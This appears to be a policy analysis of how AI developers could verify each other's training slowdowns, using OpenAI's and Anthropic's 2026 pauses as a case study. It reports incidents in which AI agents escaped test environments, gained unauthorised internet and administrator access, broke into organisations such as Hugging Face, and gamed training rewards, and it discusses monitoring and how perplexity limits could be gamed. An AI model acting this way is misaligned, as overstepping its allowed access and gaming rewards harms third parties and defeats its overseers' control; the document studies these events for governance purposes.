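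In the model, making capabilities public can make a disaster more or less likely. Developers compete less if they learn they are far apart, but they may cut corners on safety to win if they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

In 2016, Armstrong and colleagues found in an earlier model that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous than private knowledge does. Emery and colleagues attribute this to the model's extreme assumption that even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. In a race that depends more on luck, developers gain less by cutting corners. Openness is then often safer, because all but the closest competitors respond to it by investing more in safety, while competitors who don't know where they stand keep taking risks.

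Emery and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay for more calculations. The project team showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test. According to Emery and colleagues, the United States put development ahead of safety partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

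AI developers in 2026 were only months apart, so disclosing their capabilities would mostly have confirmed that the race was close. Confirming this would be dangerous if a small lead were enough to win. So far a small lead hasn't been enough, since several companies sell competing models at once. But it could become decisive if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, and the same disclosure would then be riskier.

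In the model, the loser's system can also cause a disaster. The more the outcome depends on the loser's safety work, the more dangerous the race becomes, because weaker competitors cut more corners and each side relies on the other to be careful. So a leader that shares its evidence only with its closest rival may not reach the developers that need it most.

A more radical remedy is to share the research itself. In Gan's model, labs that publish all their capability findings immediately slow to the pace they would have agreed on together, because none can get ahead and each bears all the hazard its own research adds. Commercial labs would be very unlikely to accept this, and it could be disastrous when the hazard is misuse, since criminals would get the findings too.

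### Incident reports, reviewers and government testers

A public incident report is the quickest way to give rivals something to check. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to check its own logs. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to make similar checks in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Rivals can act on such a report without trusting its publisher, because they search their own records.

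The sender still decides what to look for, and it can miss things by accident. For its July report, Anthropic used an AI agent to scan roughly 141,000 test transcripts for ones in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts that the company found in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

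A public report is also weak evidence of whether a slowdown is real. Someone has to look inside the company to check. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

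OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. This difference matters to a rival because an assessor that sees only what the company selects can, in good faith, repeat the company's account with the same gaps.

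The timing of outside reviews also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so had an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing is sound. Reviewers who arrive just before a release also can't tell whether training stopped three months earlier, and they may miss models that the developer uses only internally. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that competitors can observe the capabilities of such models only after a delay.

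Access doesn't guarantee useful findings, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish what they find. The same method would suit a slowdown. Computing records could disprove a specific claim such as "We stopped all reinforcement learning on our two largest models for two weeks," but a reviewer would have nothing to test in "We are being more careful."

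Some of the necessary measurements already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic published its current figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. It expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate on pacing.

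The most direct way to check a training pause is to look at how the developer allocates its computing power, since the share going to the paused work should fall. An evaluator could also read the training schedule from before the pause to see whether the developer had planned any runs for those weeks or had relabelled a gap between runs as a safety pause.

A government tester can give rivals evidence from a source that doesn't sell a competing product. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic noted that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A rival therefore couldn't blame the actions on a misconfigured test, as it could with Anthropic's July incidents, so the report was better evidence of a problem in the model.

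Testers can also run the same test on several developers' models, which helps a rival judge whether its own models share a hazard. But a tester that examines only models learns little about training schedules, and a Chinese developer might distrust a British government body as much as it distrusts an American company.

| Channel | What a rival can check | Whether the slowdown is real |
|---|---|---|
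| Public incident report | Its own logs, for the same behaviour | The rival must take the leader's word |
| Outside reviewer | The reviewer's findings on specific claims | Good evidence, if the reviewer sees schedules and computing records |
| Government tester | How different developers' models behave in the same test | Usually little evidence |
| Private sharing | Technical details too sensitive to publish | Possible, but plans to slow down carry legal risk |

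### Inspecting a rival state

Checking a slowdown is harder between countries because the inspector may be a spy. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors might learn other secrets. The treaty the two countries signed that year didn't cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspection.

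A large AI training run is hard to hide completely because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But the same data centre may also serve customers, run permitted research and do military work. An inspector who checks how busy the chips are could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. AI tools that detect a forbidden training run can also reveal a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records, so the inspected country shares less. That leaves more doubt about its compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand more intrusive inspection. His main remedy is monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a country has complied, and that lets the inspected country check what the monitors collected. It is still unknown whether this could work against a hostile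 state.

Some uncertainty will remain under any system, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. A country that only wants early warning of a rival's training run may tolerate a modest chance of missing a small one, but it will probably demand much stronger proof if it is asked to halt its own work.

### The perplexity proposal

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began sharing a measurement that each had kept private. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A model that is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

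OpenAI published its own scores at the same time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models less than 0.8. Pachocki admitted that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. He didn't say where the first limit should be.

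Such figures could help rivals tell whether a developer slowed down because of danger or because its progress had stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but improved sharply after that, with a further gain in an unreleased model. It is hard to portray a company with scores like these as stuck, at least in pretraining. The figures are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, the part of training that OpenAI had paused in August.

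On 30 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted laboratories to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool and offered to collaborate, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

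Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's score for overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

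Kaplan also argued that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening its model. He added that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of misalignment may be greater. Anthropic had already linked faulty reinforcement learning tasks to its own incidents. Kaplan would track loss together with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

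The scores are also hard to compare between companies, because they are averages per token. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 15, they score 1.2 and 0.8 per token. Anthropic would therefore seem closer to a shared limit than it is. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion.

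An outside auditor would still have to look for cheating. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text that contains a Z. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but subtler ones might require them to read the training code and data.

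Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods while a limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay would provide more time, and companies could improve the standard later.

It is uncertain how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier of these models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading companies, a cap could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because companies under a cap would probably put more effort into other methods.

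Perplexity has the same limitation as a check on whether a slowdown is real, because it wouldn't show a pause in reinforcement learning. A long halt in pretraining should eventually appear as a flat curve, if an auditor can confirm that the company has included its newest models.

### What competitors may tell each other

Private sharing would let a leading developer give rivals details that are too dangerous to publish. Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, for instance, depends on notifying other developers when a model fails a test. But American antitrust authorities look for private messages between competitors about slowing down.

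The antitrust risk depends on whether the companies have agreed on something. Sharing evidence of a fault lets a rival test its own models and decide for itself what to do. Telling a rival "we will stop until March if you do" could look like an offer to limit output together. A leading developer therefore probably takes less legal risk by sharing evidence of a hazard than by discussing the dates and conditions of its pause. But a rival needs those dates and conditions to check that the pause is real.

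A shared auditor reduces the antitrust risk but doesn't remove it. As Felstead observes, if one company's failed test triggers a pause at another, the separate contracts still work much like a joint restriction on output. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damages it caused, and might also face class actions. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to. The prospect of years of litigation may discourage cooperation that a court would eventually have allowed.

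Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal for perplexity limits as one that each laboratory could adopt on its own, which carries less legal risk than a formal agreement. But a company can withdraw its own promise more easily than it can leave an agreement, so its rivals have less reason to rely on that promise.

American officials could clarify the rules. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions have asked them to protect joint safety work. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. In June, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

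## The OpenAI and Anthropic training pauses of 2026 as a test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training within weeks of discovering that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both later published dated accounts, which let readers compare what had happened with what rivals knew at the time. The order of events matters because a pause can't have influenced a decision another company made before hearing of it.

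### The July breach and the first halts

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during training runs in May and June, agents using an experimental research model found unauthorised ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what it meant. They fixed that problem, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and within days the agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

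Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company made the connection the next day and published it on 21 July. A rival that had taken OpenAI's steady pace in June as a sign that its models were safe would have been mistaken, because the people in charge had not understood what their models were doing.

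Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already paused a different unreleased model that summer. The company said on 20 July that it did so after the model escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

The Hugging Face breach led to a much wider halt. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. The only public hint at the time was in the 21 July disclosure, where OpenAI (2026) mentioned strict new controls "at the cost of research velocity".

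The two-week pause in reinforcement learning is harder to date, because OpenAI has said only that it followed the incident. Altman mentioned a pause on a podcast in the last week of July. Nolan (2026), in *As the AI industry calls for help to “pace” AI development*, noted the remark on 30 July and asked whether OpenAI had already stopped some of its work. If Altman meant the two-week pause, it ended by 13 August, at least five days before OpenAI formally announced it.

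Anthropic began searching its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found the three incidents that it published on 30 July.

### Astra and Anthropic's August report

A second warning from OpenAI concerned Astra, which had played no part in the July breach. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

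OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Earlier that week, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

Anthropic, by contrast, argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page risk report it published on 14 August. In the report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5 and that its staff already used heavily. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development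 broadly.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covered the period up to 15 July, before OpenAI's disclosure. That timing may explain some of the contrast with OpenAI, although Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising the estimate.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced its two-week pause and the continuing hold on its largest training run. It restarted the large run on 28 August and disclosed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It gave no start date but listed the pause among changes made over the past month, so some of the pause probably overlapped with the report that said no pause was required.

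| Step | When it began | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops the riskiest use of frontier models in its research clusters | About 20 July | A hint on 21 July; details on 18 August |
| Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests | 23 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Probably late July | Altman's remark in late July; announcement on 18 August |
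| OpenAI holds back its largest reinforcement learning run | Not disclosed; the hold ended on 28 August | 18 August; the restart on 1 September |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules | About 7 August | 7 August |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Not disclosed | 31 August |

Rivals heard about most of this late. During OpenAI's two-week pause, they had only a podcast remark to act on, and they had no public sign of Anthropic's training pause until most of the work had resumed.

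### What stopped, what continued and what it cost

OpenAI's two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI did not mention a halt to pretraining in any of its announcements. On 18 August many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

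Anthropic's pause seems to have been narrower. Nolan described it as a pause in training unreleased models, whereas Anthropic said it paused only the riskier training tasks. But Anthropic wrote that "the majority of [reinforcement learning] has resumed", which suggests that the pause may have affected more than a few tasks. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring at the end of August.

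The largest loss that outsiders can measure is time. OpenAI lost two weeks of reinforcement learning on its newest models. It held back its largest run for longer, though for less than six weeks if the hold began after OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI called this run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" the run, so it is unclear whether the hold interrupted or postponed it.

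The monitoring will continue to use some of OpenAI's computing power. Heath pointed out that the 20% estimate does not cover all of OpenAI's internal use, but still called it "a substantial compute tax". The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that assessment in hindsight, but it suggests that the monitoring provides some protection.

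Anthropic has not said what it lost by pausing. It had made other sacrifices before July. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* presented the transfer alongside the August changes, but most of the teams had met their security goals by early summer, so the transfer can't have been a response to OpenAI's pause.

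### Which reading fits OpenAI

The evidence that OpenAI had found danger is strong, and most of it doesn't depend on the pause. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, so nobody had to take OpenAI's word that its models could break into another company. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published an outside investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Redwood attributed the agents' behaviour to a drive for high scores, not to a longer-term scheme. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

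However, the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and a company has to repair a compromised system whatever it thinks about AI risk. The first halt is therefore better evidence of a security failure than of unusually dangerous models. The hold on the largest run is more informative, because OpenAI continued it after the two-week pause to gather evidence that its models were aligned. Forlini reported that the company also told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so rivals had reason to think that something in its other models had worried it too.

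Astra was the most likely source of that worry. OpenAI had published the Preparedness Framework in 2023 and had committed to pausing development of any model that reached the Critical threshold. That commitment was a tied-hands signal with a trigger specified in advance. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. The signal was weaker because OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, although it did so openly.

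OpenAI's research does not seem to have stalled. In late July, Altman was in Washington showing senior officials the company's next family of models. By September, the company had reported that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it planned to release Astra soon. These results cover only hacking, and a model can excel at that but disappoint at other tasks. But OpenAI also restarted its large training run, when it could have cited safety as a reason to abandon the run if it had been going badly.

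A bluff, or at least some showmanship, is harder to rule out because OpenAI had a lot to gain from looking careful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public. President Trump had said on 29 July that his administration was "looking at controls" on AI, and a company that slowed itself might hope to avoid stricter ones. OpenAI may also have needed to reassure its staff. Several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left, including the head of safety systems, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. The need to reassure staff is partly evidence of danger, since a sham pause would be hard to sell to researchers who can see the models for themselves.

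The timing and contents of OpenAI's disclosures are evidence against a bluff. A company that wanted to slow its competitors would have announced the pause on its first day and kept it going for a while. OpenAI formally announced the pause only after it had ended, and restarted its largest run ten days later. In its August report, OpenAI also admitted that staff had seen warning signs in May. A company seeking only admiration would probably have left out such an embarrassing detail.

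Danger is therefore the best explanation for the pause, but the pause's length is weak evidence of danger, since a large company could also accept two weeks of partial disruption for good publicity. The victim's own detection of the breach, the outside investigation and the threshold set in advance are much stronger evidence.

Neither company was publicly listed yet, so no share price showed how investors weighed OpenAI's lost time against the risk of another accident. Heath thought that a public company making OpenAI's announcement would probably have seen a strong market reaction.

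Safety specialists disagreed more about whether OpenAI had done enough than about whether it was sincere. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and said that pacing meant taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable, and told Nolan that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

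OpenAI said in July that it had permanently deactivated the research model behind the breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, warned that this might give false assurance, because reward hacking comes from training methods more than from any particular model. His warning was more useful to rivals than the pause itself. They could not inspect the deactivated model, but they could check whether their own training rewarded the same behaviour.

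### Why Anthropic seemed to carry on

Heath offered three explanations for why Anthropic appeared calm: its models were better aligned, they were weaker, or it had seen warning signs and not disclosed them. Ten days later, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some training, but each explanation may still be partly true.

Anthropic had some reason to think its alignment work was ahead. It had spent the spring repairing faulty training tasks, and it suspects this prevented more serious incidents. But its account of its models became less favourable over the summer. On 30 July it described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). By 31 August it was blaming two alignment faults as well as poor security. A rival that read only the July account could have concluded that Anthropic's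 problem was mostly a badly configured test.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic's models were less capable than OpenAI's. Anthropic said Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It also said it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests could no longer measure increases in ability. A developer whose tests have this limitation may not know how close it is to encountering the problems a competitor has reported.

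Heath's suspicion that there were undisclosed warning signs came closest to the truth. By then Anthropic had disclosed its three July incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed another involving Mythos 5. But outsiders did not know that Anthropic considered some of its training environments too risky to run without better monitoring. In mid-August, an AI analyst who posts as ChrisGPT had told Axios that Anthropic's refusal to pause "would most likely propel them to reach AGI first". That prediction relied partly on Anthropic's refusal, which was less complete than it appeared.

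Anthropic told Axios that it had paused the environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test systems. It may have regarded this as maintenance rather than the kind of pause its risk report had called unnecessary. It was also about to publish the prospectus for its share sale, which gave it a reason not to draw attention to a problem. Whatever the reason for its silence, a bluff is very unlikely, because a company that paused to impress people would not have kept quiet while OpenAI took the credit.

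### What the disclosure did, and what the pause added

OpenAI's incident report gave Anthropic useful information. It prompted a search that uncovered incidents dating back to April, which neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it had managed to contact had noticed. Anthropic also used details of OpenAI's incident to build simulations for testing its own models, and it says the disclosure showed that it needed to strengthen the test environments themselves.

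OpenAI's pause is much less likely to have caused anything Anthropic did in July. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests before Altman's podcast remark appeared, when OpenAI had said publicly only that new controls were slowing its research. The description of the fault mattered because Anthropic could look for the same fault in its own records, and OpenAI could provide that description without losing any training time.

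Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning came later, so OpenAI's example could have influenced it. But by 24 July Anthropic had found three incidents of its own, and on 4 August the UK institute published another. With that evidence about its own models, Anthropic had little need to infer danger from OpenAI's behaviour.

The 28 July open letter from AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", makes the causes even harder to separate. Its signatories asked for help building the technical and governance tools to slow automated AI development if that development began to outrun society's ability to understand or control it. They did not call for an immediate halt. A copy of the signatory list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 names.

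| Employer | Signatories on 28 July |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |

The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours.

Some people credited the letter with the pauses. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Pacing the frontier success story?" That is doubtful for OpenAI, because Altman was already speaking of a pause in the past tense the week the letter appeared. But OpenAI researchers had helped draft the letter, so the same worries may have led to both the letter and the pause. The letter could more plausibly have influenced Anthropic, where far more people signed it.

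Axios reported that the letter's signatories also acknowledged that no laboratory could manage to slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI was probably slowing down alone as they signed. It could evidently manage a short, partial pause, but might not have managed a long one.

Isolating the effect of OpenAI's pause would require a rival that had suffered no incident of its own, had no colleagues signing the letter, and knew only that OpenAI had stopped. Neither Google nor Meta fits this description better than Anthropic. The most likely effect of OpenAI's announcement was on what Anthropic said. Anthropic revealed its own pause thirteen days later, after commentators had begun to ask why it was continuing. OpenAI's announcement may have made silence more awkward, or made it easier for Anthropic to admit to a pause without looking weak. Anthropic has not given either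 as a reason.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Other developers had little time to respond while a pause was in force. OpenAI's hold on its largest run was public for only ten days before it ended, and the two-week pause had ended before the announcement. Only the delay to Astra, announced on 7 August, gave competitors a few weeks' notice. Their conduct in August is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a long slowdown they could watch from the start.

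**Google** was trying to speed up. On 5 August it announced that Demis Hassabis was stepping aside as chief executive of DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at the time, "We have to accelerate all this work", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). This was before OpenAI's formal announcement, and Google had its own reasons to hurry. Its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, and it said it had already begun training Gemini 4 (Fortune, 2026). No response from Google to either pause is documented, although 191 of its employees had signed the letter.

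Meta's leaders took different public positions. In the week that its chief scientist signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the benefits of making AI widely available outweighed the risks "by quite a margin", and urged the United States to accelerate. Meta also raised the lower end of its planned capital spending for the year, making the range $130 billion to $145 billion.

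On 6 August Meta confirmed its own model's breach in one of Irregular's tests and said it was investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). No record exists of a training pause at Meta that summer. Meta had direct evidence that its model could do something like what OpenAI's had done, so if it kept training, ignorance of the hazard wasn't the reason. It may have thought fixing the test was enough, or it may have paused some work without saying so, as Anthropic did.

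xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had become SpaceXAI after a merger with his rocket company, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to Basenor's *Grok in August 2026* (2026). It has no documented response to the pauses. The training behind that release must have taken place earlier, so the date says little about what the company thought of OpenAI's warning.

There is also no documented response from the main Chinese developers, beyond the suspicious press commentary described earlier. They kept gaining ground. *China's Open AI Models Reshape Global AI Landscape* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly achieved 95% of Fable 5's performance at 70% lower operating cost, and that Alibaba added to the trend on 3 August. At the end of the month, DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion in new funding, according to Nolan's *Chinese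 open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

These developers had been closing the gap well before the pauses. Hajdari cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. Their progress in August therefore doesn't show that the pauses encouraged them. With so small a lead, OpenAI and Anthropic would have risked falling behind if they had paused for longer.

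Both American companies competed hard for customers while parts of their training were on hold, so a rival that watched only their products would have seen no slowdown. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in mid-August that OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80%, and that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5.

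### The September calls for pacing

On 1 September both companies returned to their next products. OpenAI said it would release Astra soon, but would at first limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed these tests itself, but the results are some evidence that it used the delay to work on the fault it had reported.

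Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos the same day, one day after revealing its pause. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that the safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Customers had complained about refusals of harmless requests, so the change does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had become less careful. But a rival looking for signs that Anthropic was still alarmed would not have found any in this release.

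Anthropic's post of 31 August called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". In September, Amodei called for a slowdown that would bind everyone, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call.

Their companies were in conflict. On 28 August OpenAI had said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that Musk's SpaceX had just bought. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI to end agreement with SpaceX's AI coding tool Cursor* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Two companies that can't rely on an ordinary supply contract would need very good verification before either trusted the other to stop training.

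The calls did not immediately change the speed of development. OpenAI had already restarted its largest run, and Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. The White House accord at the end of September set no limit on speed. Hassabis's support was also weaker evidence of Google's plans than it would have been a few months earlier, because he was handing over the running of DeepMind. There is no documented slowdown at Google or SpaceXAI after their leaders' statements.

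Anthropic did go further with its pretraining delay in November. It had its own reasons, so the delay is not clear evidence that the September calls changed its mind. But this time it announced the delay near the beginning, and competitors had several weeks to decide how to respond.
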